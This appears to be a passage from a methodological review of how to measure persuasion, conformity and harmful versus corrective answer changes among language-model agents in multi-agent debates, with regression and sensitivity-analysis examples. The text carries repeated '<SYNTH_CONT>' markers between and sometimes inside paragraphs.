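| | Hard | 16 of 40 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| | All | 17 of 50 (34%) | 55 of 250 (22%) |

Most of the weak model's correct answers are on easy questions, and the strong model errs mostly on hard ones. An analyst who controlled only for correctness would therefore wrongly conclude that the weak model is better at spreading correct answers and that the strong model's errors are unusually likely to spread.

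It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) links how often a model accepts a suggested wrong option to its uncertainty beforehand. But when Hao and colleagues predicted which correct GPT-4o agents would adopt a wrong answer, adding the question's category and difficulty raised the score only from 0.793 to 0.797, where 0.5 is guessing. Their sample contained only questions on which copies of the model disagreed, which excludes most very easy ones, so difficulty varied less and could improve the prediction less.

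### Are models easier to mislead than to correct?

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) ran the most direct comparison of harmful and corrective influence. They gave 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven datasets to four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. Four of the datasets were reasoning tasks, such as tracking shuffled objects. The others were MMLU-Pro, TruthfulQA and the science questions in ARC-Challenge.

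Each model answered alone, then saw six simulated peers and answered again. The peers had human first names and stated an answer in one sentence, with no reasons. There were three main conditions:

- **Mixed peers:** three gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.
- **All-wrong peers:** all six gave the same wrong answer, chosen at random.
- **All-correct peers:** all six gave the correct answer.

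Qu and colleagues found that, compared with mixed peers, all-wrong peers raised the harm rate from 15.6% to 62.9%, while all-correct peers raised the correction rate from 32.7% to 51.5%. In their regression, all-wrong peers multiplied the odds of a harmful flip by 28.5, and all-correct peers multiplied the odds of a corrective flip by 5.2. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen.

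They offer two possible reasons for the gap. A bare answer may make a model doubt itself without helping it solve a question it missed. The questions that models initially got wrong were also probably harder, which may limit how much peers can help.

Correct starting answers came from easier questions, so the models should have been less likely to abandon them, but they still abandoned 62.9% of them.

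The choice of baseline is a bigger problem for the headline comparison. With mixed peers, three of the six already give the correct answer, so moving to all-correct peers adds three correct votes. Moving to all-wrong peers removes three correct votes and raises one wrong answer from at most one vote to six. The increases of 47 and 19 percentage points are therefore responses to changes of very different sizes. The two unanimous conditions differ from each other by 11 points (62.9% against 51.5%).

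The models also differed a great deal:

| Model | Harm rate, mixed peers | Harm rate, all wrong | Correction rate, mixed peers | Correction rate, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |

Qwen2.5-7B followed unanimous peers almost every time, and slightly more often when they were right. Its large asymmetry comes entirely from the baseline. For Mistral-7B, the correction rate rose by 15.5 points and the harm rate by 9.6.

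Another result in the paper allows a comparison that holds difficulty fixed, because it uses the same initially wrong answers to the same questions. The models switched to the peers' answer in 56.8% of these cases when all the peers gave the same wrong answer, and in 52.7% when all the peers gave the correct one. Both figures average over prompts with and without an authority label, such as "team leader", on one of the peers. The first figure is an underestimate, because the peers' wrong answer was sometimes the one the model had already given. So these models followed a unanimous group to a wrong answer at least as readily as to the correct one. One possible explanation is that a model that misses a question often finds the correct answer less plausible than another wrong one.

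### Why free debates gave the opposite ordering

In Hao's free debates, corrective adoption exceeded harmful adoption by almost 9 points after standardising for support. The number of allies explains much of the apparent contradiction with Qu's result. Qu's receivers, who had no supporters in either unanimous condition, were easier to mislead than to correct. Hao's isolated receivers were too, but they make up only 12% of the standardised sample, so the receivers with allies determine the overall result.

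Qu suggested that peers needed to give reasons. This fits the free debates less well, because reading peers' reasoning barely changed Hao's overall gap and made isolated receivers even easier to mislead than to correct.

Whether the receiver reasons may matter more. When Qu and colleagues told the models to think step by step, the harm rate under all-wrong peers fell from 63.9% to 36.5% and the correction rate under all-correct peers fell from 52.7% to 32.5%, which narrowed the gap between the two rates from 11 points to 4. Hao always asked agents for their reasoning, while Qu and colleagues asked only for an answer and a confidence score in their main prompts.

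*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 models and found that one wrong peer reversed 11.2% of correct MMLU answers, and four who agreed on a wrong answer reversed 22.8%. The models, questions and number of peers differ from Qu's, but a harm rate of 62.9% is probably not typical of language models.

Qu's questions also included some that a model would almost never get right, which lowers the correction rate, and some that it would almost never get wrong, which lowers the harm rate. Hao's disagreement questions exclude most of both kinds. Hao also dropped receivers that changed their answers without peers. Qu did not, and Qu's models changed 25.3% of answers even when all six peers said only that they were unsure.

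The two studies are therefore compatible. An isolated agent seems easier to mislead than to correct, at least in GPT-4o and most of Qu's small models, while GPT-4o agents with some support are easier to correct than to mislead. The surplus of harmful flips that Wynn and colleagues found in natural debates isn't evidence for either result, because it also depends on how many agents started out right.

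### Comparing answers to the same question

The cleanest way to control for difficulty is to compare senders on the same question. The receiver starts from the same wrong answer in two runs, reading a correct message from the strong model in one and a correct message from the weak model in the other. This works only on questions both senders get right. In the invented example, that is at most 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones, so the result would mostly describe easy questions.

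A similar design can compare harm with correction. Suppose a receiver answers one question ten times alone and gets it right six times. The analyst then shows a wrong peer answer in the six correct runs and a correct peer answer in the four wrong ones. If the receiver switches to the peer's answer in two of the six and two of the four, the harmful and corrective rates on that question are 33% and 50%. One question is weak evidence, but averaging the difference between the two rates over many questions compares harm with correction at equal difficulty. Groups of copies of the same model already provide some of these comparisons when the copies disagree.

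#### Estimating each model's chance of being right

When the same question can't supply both cases, the analyst can estimate difficulty by asking each model the question several times outside the debate. The sender's success rate helps identify lucky guesses, because a model that guesses at random among four options has only a 0.4% chance of repeating a correct guess in all four further samples. The receiver's success rate shows how firmly it holds its answer.

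If these samples sort the questions in the invented example into easy and hard, giving the two groups equal weight makes the senders tie, at 50% for correct answers and 25% for wrong ones. The difficulty estimate should leave out the starting answer used in the debate. Otherwise, every initially correct case will look slightly easier just because that answer was correct.

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a simple version of this in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*. They gave a receiving model a task and supporting evidence, and classed the task as solvable if the model got it right alone in at least two of three runs. A model that guessed independently each time on a four-option question would pass this test 16% of the time. They also ran the model at temperature 0, and for the main receiver, a single run gave the same classification as the three-run rule on more than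 96% of tasks. Five or ten samples at the debate's temperature would give a better estimate of a model's chance of being right.

A regression can also give each question its own baseline, called a question effect. But a receiver may be more likely to adopt one wrong answer than another to the same question, just as the models tested by Rajasekaran and Vasileiou adopted some words from a group but not others. It therefore helps to record how often the receiver gives the sender's particular answer when answering alone, as well as how often it answers correctly.

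### Should argument quality be held fixed?

Like correctness, difficulty is a confounder, so the analyst should hold it fixed. Argument quality is usually a mediator, meaning a step through which the sender affects the receiver. A strong model may write better arguments, and receivers may adopt its answers because of them.

Suppose a strong model and a weak model both give correct answers to equally hard questions. The strong model includes a derivation that the receiver can check in 80% of its messages, and the weak model does so in 40%. Receivers adopt 60% of answers that come with a derivation and 30% of those that don't. The strong model's adoption rate is then 54%, against 42% for the weak model. This 12-point difference disappears if we compare only messages with derivations, or only messages without them. But the strong model is still more persuasive overall, because it includes derivations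 more often.

The main estimate should therefore not control for argument quality. Any estimate of rhetorical power, which holds quality fixed, should be reported separately.

Comparing arguments of equal quality can favour the weaker model unless the analyst also controls for question difficulty. A weak model's best arguments tend to be about easy questions, while equally good arguments from a strong model may be about harder ones.

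#### A wrong answer can come with useful reasoning

The correctness of a message's answer is a poor proxy for the quality of its argument. *Wrong but Useful* (2026) distinguishes whether the answer is right from whether the message helps its reader succeed, and finds that some messages with wrong answers repeatedly helped a Gemma model.

Gong and colleagues show that the effect of a wrong answer can depend on how difficult the question is for the receiver. On one set of multi-step questions, Kimi-K2.6 sent wrong answers on 87, yet its messages raised the receiver's score by 10.5 points on average. They lowered the score by 22.8 points on the 18 questions the receiver could solve alone and raised it by 19.1 on the other 69. In 86% of the cases where a wrong message helped, the correct answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning. An analyst who recorded only that the sender was wrong would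 expect none of the 87 messages to help.

A stated conclusion can also influence a model without a sound argument behind it. In another test, Gong and colleagues took correct messages and changed only the final answer and at most one sentence stating the conclusion. On the same kind of multi-step question, GPT-4o-mini then got wrong 12 of the 48 questions it had answered correctly with the original message. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 13 of 51 wrong, but Kimi-K2.6 got only 3 of 49 wrong. On database queries, the change caused 1 error in 113 cases across the three models.

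### Separating the answer, the reasons and the label

Batra and colleagues took cases from real debates in which a receiver disagreed with a peer, and showed the receiver the peer's full message, only the final answer, only the reasoning, or no peer message. They then measured, in log-odds, how far each version moved the receiver's preference from its own previous answer towards the peer's. A shift of 1 multiplies the odds that the receiver chooses the peer's answer over its own by about 2.7.

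For Qwen3.5-9B, the answer alone produced a shift of 0.59, the reasoning alone 1.31, and the full message 1.95. The reasoning therefore accounts for 69% of the sum of the two separate shifts. For Gemma-4-E4B, it accounts for 60%. The separate shifts don't always add up to the full message's shift. Their sum is 0.69 lower for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.43 higher for Gemma.

The result supports treating reasoning as a major route of influence, but it doesn't show that better reasoning has more influence. The reasoning probably revealed the peer's answer in many cases even without its final line, and the test didn't compare good arguments with bad ones. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) proposes measuring these effects separately, with one contrast between social and solo prompts and another between stronger and weaker arguments.

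Batra and colleagues also changed who the text seemed to come from while keeping its wording the same. The table gives the resulting shifts in log-odds, along with the effect of only moving the text to a different place in the prompt:

| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label the peer's text as the receiver's own | +0.75 | +1.09 | +1.30 |
| Move the text, keeping its label | −0.02 | +0.02 | −0.03 |
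| Poor to strong track record | +0.56 | +0.88 | +1.91 |
| Ordinary member of the public to professor | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.79 |

A stated track record mattered more than professional status in all three models. A professor with a poor record was less persuasive than a peer with no description.

Gong and colleagues found no detectable effect of source labels. When GPT-4o-mini read the same wrong message on 64 questions it could solve alone, it gave up the correct answer 26.6% of the time if the message came from a "teammate", 25.0% if it came from an "unverified tool" and 28.1% if it had no label. This may be because the labels give little information about how reliable the source has been. It may also be because Gong measured changes in answers, while Batra measured changes in preference, which may be too small to change the answer. If agents in a debate see each other's names or past scores,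 the effect of those labels is part of the sender's measured influence. The best way to measure that effect is to swap the labels between identical messages.

Batra's models all had 8 to 10 billion parameters, and each debated only with copies of itself. The relative influence of answers, reasons and labels may be different when a small model reads messages from a much larger one.

### Wrong answers with more specific reasons

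Hao and colleagues tested how far reasons help a wrong answer spread. In 500 cases, they told a model that its previous answer was the correct one, then showed it a single peer with a fixed wrong answer. The peer's message had four versions:

- **Answer only:** the peer stated the wrong answer.
- **Assertion:** the peer also claimed that it was correct.
- **Generic text:** the peer wrote a paragraph that sounded like reasoning but could apply to almost any question, for example that the option fits the overall context.
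- **Specific rationale:** the peer gave a plausible but false argument about the question itself.

| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Assertion | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Specific rationale | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

All three models adopted the wrong answer most often when it came with a specific rationale, which raised adoption over generic text by 8.8 points for GPT-4o, 25.4 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 18.0 for Qwen3-Plus. Generic text had no consistent effect compared with a bare assertion, making GPT-4o more likely to adopt the answer but DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely. In a second version of the experiment, generic text raised GPT-4o's adoption by only 2 points over the answer alone, while a specific rationale added another 12.

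These percentages don't estimate how often wrong arguments succeed in ordinary debates. The 500 cases came from 100 questions, which Hao and colleagues chose from those where GPT-4o agents appeared to have given up correct answers after reading peers' reasoning. The supposed previous answer was also often not the one GPT-4o had given. It had given the correct answer in only 253 cases, and in 193 others it had given the answer that the peer now defended. In some of the 322 cases where GPT-4o adopted the peer's answer in the answer-only condition, it may have been returning to its own earlier answer.

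The differences between versions are more informative than the rates because every version used the same cases. But they don't isolate argument quality, because the messages also differed in length. The generic text was about 130 tokens longer than the assertion, and the specific rationale was about 100 tokens longer than the generic text. A test with messages of equal length would be more convincing.

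The sample may also explain why the benefit of giving reasons looks so large. For GPT-4o, a specific rationale raised adoption by 22.6 points over the answer alone. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, a one-line rationale added only 2.1 points on MMLU, averaged over 23 models. Some of that difference may be due to length, since one line is much less than a full argument. The same study found that expressing certainty made a peer less persuasive in at least 21 of the 23 models, so a confident tone is not a good measure of argument quality.

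### How large would a hidden difference have to be?

Some differences will remain unmeasured even after careful adjustment. A sensitivity analysis shows how large such a difference would have to be to account for the entire result.

Suppose some cases have a hidden property, such as the receiver being unsure of its answer. Let $\delta$ be the amount by which the property raises the adoption rate, and $d$ the difference between the two groups in how common it is. If the property has the same effect in both groups, it creates a false gap of

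$$\text{bias} = d \times \delta$$

In the invented example, 80% of the weak model's correct answers were on easy questions, compared with 50% of the strong model's. Receivers adopted correct answers 40 percentage points more often on easy questions than on hard ones. The false gap is therefore 0.30 × 40 = 12 points, which is the whole difference between 62% and 50%.

The same formula can test Hao's standardised gap of 8.75 points between corrective and harmful adoption, whose 95% interval starts at 4.27. Wrong receivers may simply be less sure of their answers than correct ones, which would make them readier to switch. The table shows how much more common uncertainty would have to be among wrong receivers:

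| If being unsure raises adoption by | To erase the gap of 8.75 points | To erase the lower end of 4.27 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 88 points more common | 43 points more common |
| 20 points | 44 points more common | 21 points more common |
| 40 points | 22 points more common | 11 points more common |

A strong effect of uncertainty could explain the result, but a weak one couldn't plausibly do so. The agents' stated confidence is little help in judging how strong the effect is. It averaged 99.5 out of 100 for correct starting answers and 97.2 for wrong ones, so it barely distinguishes sure agents from unsure ones. The support counts help more. Because the agents are copies of one model, the peers' answers are also extra samples of what the receiver might have said. Standardising over support therefore already roughly matches receivers on how consistently the model gives its answer,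 though not on how hard the question is.

Qu's comparison is less secure. Suppose that on some questions the correct answer looks so implausible to a model that it is 40 percentage points less likely to follow unanimous peers. Such questions would account for the whole 11-point gap between the unanimous conditions if they were 29 points more common among wrong starting answers than questions with an equivalent obstacle were among correct ones. A difference of that size is easy to believe, because a model that starts with a wrong answer has already rejected the correct one.

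A sensitivity analysis can't show whether an unmeasured difference exists. The best guide to how large its effect could plausibly be is the effect of a difference the analyst has measured. If adjusting for sampled difficulty changes the gap between two senders by 3 points, an unmeasured difference with a similar effect could erase a remaining gap of 2 points. It would need an effect five times as large to erase a gap of 15.

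## Regression models that separate being right from being convincing

When a table's cells have too few cases to compare, a regression can use every case to estimate how each factor changes the chance of adoption with the others held fixed. But the analyst has to assume how the factors combine.

### One row per disagreement

The data have one row for each sender, receiver and question on which the two start from different answers. The outcome is 1 if the receiver's next answer is the sender's, and 0 otherwise. Take the invented three-agent question from earlier, whose correct answer is C. Agent 1 starts with C, and agents 2 and 3 start with B. After reading one another, agent 1 moves to B, agent 2 moves to C and agent 3 stays put. That gives four rows:

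| Sender | Receiver | Sender right | Receiver right | Other peers with sender's answer | Peers with receiver's answer | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Agents 2 and 3 agree, so no row pairs them.

Write $P$ for the probability that receiver $r$ adopts the answer of sender $s$ on question $j$. A logistic regression models the logarithm of the odds, $P/(1-P)$, because log-odds can take any value while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1:

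$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + \beta_1 C_s + \beta_2 C_r + \gamma_1 n_s + \gamma_2 n_r + p_s + q_r + u_j$$

- $\alpha$ is the baseline, which applies when both agents are wrong and nobody else holds either answer.
- $C_s$ is 1 if the sender is right, and $C_r$ is 1 if the receiver is right. They can't both be 1, because two agents that are right agree.
- $n_s$ counts the other peers who hold the sender's answer, and $n_r$ counts the peers who hold the receiver's.
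- $p_s$ is the sender's persuasiveness, with one value for each model.
- $q_r$ is the receiver's susceptibility, also with one value for each model.
- $u_j$ is the question effect, which raises or lowers adoption for every pair on question $j$.

Only differences between models are meaningful here, so the analyst sets one model's $p$ and $q$ to zero and interprets the other models' values relative to that model's.

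The question effect doesn't fully control for difficulty, because it is a single number per question and so shifts adoption of correct and wrong answers in the same direction. In the earlier example, receivers adopted correct answers less often on hard questions than on easy ones (30% against 70%) but adopted wrong answers more often (40% against 10%). The regression therefore has to let the effect of $C_s$ vary with difficulty, which the analyst can measure by sampling each model's answers outside the debate.

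If there is a no-peer control, each row gets a matching row from the control run, with the outcome set to 1 if the receiver ended on the sender's answer without reading the sender's message. A term for "message shown" then measures the peer effect. In the earlier figures, reading the message raised the adoption of correct answers from 22% to 60%, which multiplies the odds by 5.3, and of wrong answers from 8% to 20%, which multiplies them by 2.9.

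### Refitting the invented debate

The original example, in which models with accuracies of 80% and 50% follow the same rule, has 550 disagreements in 1,000 questions. Each disagreement gives one row in each direction, for a total of 1,100 rows. The regression omits the terms for support and difficulty, because two agents leave no support to count and difficulty doesn't vary in this example.

| Terms in the model | Odds ratio, strong sender against weak | 95% interval |
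|---|---|---|
| Sender only | 2.5 | 2.0 to 3.3 |
| Sender and starting state | 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.4 |

The first odds ratio compares 275 adoptions and 275 refusals for the strong sender with 155 and 395 for the weak one. It falls to exactly 1 once $C_s$ and $C_r$ are added to the regression, so correctness accounts for all of the strong sender's apparent influence. When both agents are wrong, the fitted odds of adoption are 0.43 (a probability of 30%). A correct sender multiplies these odds by 3.5, to 1.5 (60%), and a correct receiver multiplies them by 0.58, to 0.25 (20%).

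The two models would really differ if the strong model's wrong answers won over a correct weak model 35% of the time instead of 20%, with everything else unchanged. The strong model's adoptions would rise from 275 to 290 of 550, so its crude influence would rise only from 50% to 53%, a change an analyst could easily overlook. The adjusted comparison would show 35% for the strong model's errors against 20% for the weak model's.

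A regression with a single sender term would put the strong model's odds ratio at about 1.35 in every starting state, although the model has no advantage when it is right. Letting the sender term take a separate value in each starting state recovers the true odds ratios, which are 1.0 when the sender is right, 2.2 when the sender is wrong and the receiver is right, and 1.0 when both are wrong.

This approach makes the estimates less precise. The 35% is based on the 100 questions that the strong model gets wrong and the weak one gets right, so its 95% interval runs from 26% to 44%. The 15-point difference from the weak model's rate has a 95% interval of 5 to 25 points. A test of 200 questions would have only 20 such cases, and the interval for the difference would run from −8 to 38 points.

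A more accurate strong model leaves fewer cases in which it could mislead the weak one. If the strong model were 95% accurate and the weak model 50%, 1,000 questions would contain only 25 such cases. A regression can't make up for this shortage, because none of its other 1,000 or so rows has a correct receiver reading a wrong answer from the strong model.

### Why two models are not enough

The 35% and the 20% also have two possible explanations. The strong model's errors may be more persuasive, or the weak model may give up correct answers more easily. With two models, the strong one sends exactly when the weak one receives, so the coefficient on the sender is really

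$$(p_S - p_W) + (q_W - q_S)$$

and no amount of data will split it into its two parts. A third model, M, does split it, because it can read both models and both can read it. The table gives the rate at which a correct receiver adopts a wrong answer under each explanation:

| Sender and receiver | Strong model is more persuasive | Weak model is more susceptible |
|---|---|---|
| Strong to weak | 35% | 35% |
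| Weak to strong | 20% | 20% |
| Strong to M | 35% | 20% |
| Weak to M | 20% | 20% |
| M to weak | 20% | 35% |
| M to strong | 20% | 20% |

The first two rows are identical, and the third and fifth decide the question. Three models give six ordered pairs for estimating five quantities: a baseline, two differences in persuasiveness and two in susceptibility. That leaves one spare comparison for checking whether the effects of persuasiveness and susceptibility are additive. Four models give twelve pairs for seven quantities, which leaves five spare comparisons and allows a much better check.

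The receiver terms probably matter more than the sender terms. Laustsen and colleagues found that susceptibility varied about twice as much as persuasiveness across models and tasks, with standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.10. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), which pairs persuading models with sceptical ones, likewise reports that some sceptics revised their beliefs substantially regardless of which model was arguing. Neither result controls for correctness. But if receivers differ this much, a sender that happens to face easily persuaded receivers will look persuasive in any analysis that omits the receiver terms.

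Giving each receiver its own term is also safer than using its accuracy to stand in for its susceptibility. On GSM8K, Wynn and colleagues found that the strongest and weakest of their three models were both far less likely to make harmful flips than the middle one.

Some analyses give each debater only one score. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) ranks debaters with a Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds that one beats another depend on the difference between their scores. A single score suits contests with a winner, but for adoption data it would combine a model's persuasiveness with its resistance to persuasion. A model that persuades everyone and believes everyone could then get the same score as one that does neither. Gemma-27B was close to the first kind of model in the experiments by Laustsen and colleagues, where it was the most susceptible receiver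 and also scored high as a sender.

#### Pairing a model with its own copy

The other way to separate the two effects is to add same-model pairs. Including strong-to-strong and weak-to-weak debates gives four ordered pairs, which is enough to estimate a baseline, one difference in persuasiveness and one in susceptibility. The fourth pair also lets the regression account for a general tendency to be persuaded more easily by the same model, provided that both models have it to the same degree.

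How strongly a model is influenced may well depend on which models it reads. When GPT-OSS-20B read other models instead of copies of itself, its influence scores as a receiver dropped by 17% to 79%, depending on the dataset, while Llama-70B's rose by 13% to 27%. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* also found that only certain models were highly receptive to arguments in their own style.

Copies of a model also disagree only on items where the model's own answer varies. In the sarcasm task of Laustsen and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B gave mixed answers on 58% of items and Qwen-7B on 0.4%, so same-model pairs would cover more than half of the task for one model and almost none for the other. Adding a third model is more useful than adding same-model pairs. If the data do include such pairs, the analyst should give them their own terms or fit the regression without them.

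### When several peers share an answer

When an agent adopts an answer that several peers hold, a regression on pairs still counts a full adoption for each of those peers. Agent 1 moved to B once, but the four-row table records the move twice. The support term reduces this double counting but does not eliminate it.

A choice model has one row per receiver and question, and predicts which answer option the receiver will pick. Each option $k$ gets a score:

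$$V_k = \kappa_r\,\text{own}_k + \beta\,\text{correct}_k + \gamma\, n_k + \sum_{s\ \text{holds}\ k} p_s + \lambda \log b_{rk}$$

Here $\text{own}_k$ is 1 for the receiver's own starting answer and $\text{correct}_k$ is 1 for the correct one. $n_k$ is the number of peers who hold option $k$, $\gamma$ is the pull of one such peer of average persuasiveness, and $p_s$ is how far a particular sender departs from that average. $b_{rk}$ is how often the receiver picks $k$ without any peers. Susceptibility now appears as $\kappa_r$, the receiver's attachment to its own answer: the lower it is, the more easily the receiver moves. The probability of picking $k$ is its share of the exponentiated scores:

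$$P(k) = \frac{e^{V_k}}{\sum_l e^{V_l}}$$

Suppose a receiver starts with D on a question whose correct answer is C. Two peers answer B and one answers C. Attachment adds 1.5 to an answer's score, correctness adds 0.8 and each supporting peer adds 0.7, ignoring the no-peer term. The scores are 0 for A, 1.4 for B, 1.5 for C and 1.5 for D, so the receiver picks them with probabilities of 7%, 29%, 32% and 32%. If one of the two peers behind B has a persuasiveness of 0.5 above average, B rises to 40%, and C and D fall to 27% each. The extra persuasiveness lowers the probability of the correct answer as well as that of the receiver's own, an effect that a regression on pairs can't represent.

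The model also includes answers that nobody proposed. When Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o agents only their peers' answers, 295 of the agents' 2,436 flips (12%) ended on such an answer. A regression on pairs would code these flips as non-adoptions, the same as keeping the original answer.

The model still has two limits. If two senders always give the same answer, the model can estimate only their combined influence, not each one's contribution. It also assumes that when one option becomes more attractive, the others lose in proportion to their current shares. But a new argument for one numerical answer may reduce the share of a similar answer more than that of an unrelated one.

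#### Support doesn't have one fixed price

Both models give every additional supporter the same effect. Hao and colleagues published adoption rates for each level of support, which can be used to test this assumption. When agents saw only answers, each ally multiplied a correct receiver's odds of harmful adoption by an average of 0.31 between zero and three allies. For a wrong receiver with a correct peer, each ally multiplied the odds of a correction by 0.54. Allies protected correct answers more than wrong ones, so the support term should differ by starting state.

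When agents also read the reasoning, a first ally lowered the correction rate only from 75.8% to 73.1%, but a second lowered it to 43.5%. Because the effect wasn't linear, with enough data it is safer to estimate a separate effect for each number of allies than a single slope.

### Turning odds ratios back into probabilities

Readers tend to take an odds ratio of 2 to mean "twice as likely", which is roughly true only for rare events. Doubling the odds raises a 5% adoption rate to 9.5%, but a 50% rate only to 67%.

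Odds ratios also grow when a model adds terms for questions, even if those terms remove no bias. Suppose unanimous peers multiply the odds of adoption by 9 on every question. Adoption then rises from 10% to 50% on half the questions and from 50% to 90% on the other half. Average adoption rises from 30% to 70%, which is an odds ratio of 5.4. Both ratios are correct, but 9 is the ratio for each question and 5.4 is the ratio for adoption averaged over the whole set.

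Qu and colleagues fit a mixed-effects model with terms for the question, the task and the receiving model. It gives odds ratios of 28.5 for harmful flips and 5.2 for corrective ones, while the raw rates give only 9.2 and 2.2. They note that with so many rows, statistical significance is "essentially guaranteed", so only the size of an effect is informative. But the size depends on the scale. The paper describes the harmful effect as five times the corrective one, but in percentage points (47 against 19) it is two and a half times as large.

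The remedy is to report predicted probabilities. The analyst predicts adoption for every row as if the strong model had sent the message to the weak one, averages the predictions, and then repeats this for the other direction. This is standardisation with a regression in place of a table. In the original example, both averages are 39%. When the strong model's errors become more persuasive, the strong-to-weak average rises to 46% and the weak-to-strong average stays at 39%. The two directions differ only for wrong answers sent to a correct receiver, where adoption is 35% from strong to weak and 20% from weak to strong.

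### Fewer independent cases than rows

A group of five agents that splits three to two produces 12 rows from one question, which carry less information than 12 rows from separate questions. If the correlation between rows on the same question is 0.3, then 1,200 rows from 100 questions estimate an overall adoption rate about as precisely as 280 independent rows, and the margin of error is about twice what it would be if all the rows were independent. For comparisons between senders, the correlation can widen or narrow the interval. Resampling whole questions and refitting the model each time accounts for the correlation in both cases.

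If researchers run the same question several times, the resampling must keep all the repeats together. If agents carry memory from one question to the next, the resampling unit must be larger still. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) let eight copies of one model discuss a budget for 30 rounds and then gave them an unrelated personality questionnaire. Their answers had drifted about 0.9 points further than those of copies that had the same instructions but never talked. Zheng and colleagues conclude that each group of eight is a single observation.

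Talking may not be the whole cause of the drift. Copies that wrote the same amount alone drifted by 0.7 points more than the silent ones, and the remaining difference between them and the copies that talked could be chance. The cause hardly matters for the statistics, because agents that share a history aren't independent either way. The question is still the right unit in the usual debate, where every question starts from an empty prompt.

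Small cells can also make the estimated log-odds infinite. This happens if, for example, a weak model is the only agent to be right on 6 questions and its peers adopt its answer all 6 times. The software will then report either an implausibly large coefficient or an error. Adding half an adoption and half a refusal keeps the log-odds finite, with an adoption rate of 6.5 out of 7, or 93%.

Partial pooling is more systematic. It treats the senders' effects as draws from a common distribution and pulls the uncertain ones towards the average. Suppose senders typically differ by 0.4 in log-odds, and one sender's estimate is 0.8 with a standard error of 0.6. Pooling shrinks that estimate to about 0.25. This is a sensible guess when there is little data, but it makes rarely tested senders look average. The raw counts belong next to the pooled estimate so that readers can distinguish an average sender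 from one with too little data to judge.

### Later rounds and the reflection problem

In round 1, the answer a sender argues for is its own. From round 2 onwards, it may be partly the receiver's work.

Suppose agent A starts with answer B and agent S starts with answer C. In round 1 they persuade each other and swap answers. In round 2, A reads S's argument for B and returns to B. This is counted in the round 2 row as an adoption due to S, though S held B only because A had argued for it.

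Economists call a general version of this the reflection problem, after a 1993 paper by Charles Manski. When members of a group influence each other, each person's behaviour changes along with the group's, and the data alone don't show which caused which. *Who Matters to Whom?* (2026) summarises the solution as "excluded variation". In a debate, this means something that changes what the sender says and affects the receiver only through the sender.

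In a debate where everyone reads everyone, no agent's starting answer reaches another agent only through a third. *Peer effect analysis with latent processes* (2025) mentions peer groups that don't overlap as one way to create an indirect path like this. Three agents in a line are enough if A reads only S and S reads T. T's starting answer then affects what S says in round 1, and A encounters it only in round 2, through S.

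But all three agents answer the same question, so T and A may both be wrong because the question is hard. The same paper warns that estimates become more tenuous with many small networks whose members share such influences, and several hundred three-agent debates fit that description.

An experimenter can avoid this by choosing T's answer at random or, more directly, by replaying round 2 with a different message from S. Running one debate several times from the same starting answers would also show how much its outcome depended on an agent changing its answer by chance early on. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) uses this design for recommendations. Agents first choose alone, then in several parallel "worlds" where later agents see earlier agents' recommendations as popularity counts.

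Where researchers can't replay a debate, coefficients from later rounds are best read as descriptions of who ended up agreeing with whom.

### A regression on whole teams

Wu and colleagues fitted a linear regression to 745 debates about Knight-Knave-Spy puzzles. The model predicts a team's final accuracy, meaning the share of players whose role the team got right, from its starting accuracy and about a dozen other features. The coefficient on starting accuracy is 0.600 (standard error 0.100), so, other things equal, a team that starts 10 points higher ends 6 points higher. The model explains 39% of the variance ($R^2$ = 0.393).

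This regression controls for initial correctness, but its unit is the team, so it doesn't distinguish senders from receivers. The transition matrix shows that the slope on starting accuracy alone can't separate harm from correction. Final accuracy is $b + a(1-h-b)$, where $a$ is starting accuracy, $h$ the harm rate and $b$ the correction rate, so with constant rates the slope is $1-h-b$. A slope of 0.6 fits both a harm rate of 5% with a correction rate of 35% and a harm rate of 30% with a correction rate of 10%. A team starting at 50% accuracy would rise to 65% in the first case and fall to 40% in the second. The published coefficient isn't exactly this slope, because the regression has further terms for starting accuracy, but it has the same ambiguity.

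Those further terms include the starting accuracy of the team's strong and weak members. The coefficient is 0.170 for the strong member and 0.018 for the weak member, with standard errors of about 0.09. Neither is clearly different from zero, so they are weak evidence that strong agents have more influence. Even a clear difference would be little evidence of persuasion, because every member's answer counts in the closing vote whether or not it convinced anyone.

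The paper also lists team size as one of the strongest predictors, with a coefficient of 0.066 per agent. But the fourth agent added to its three-agent teams was the strongest, so the coefficient combines the effects of team size and agent strength.

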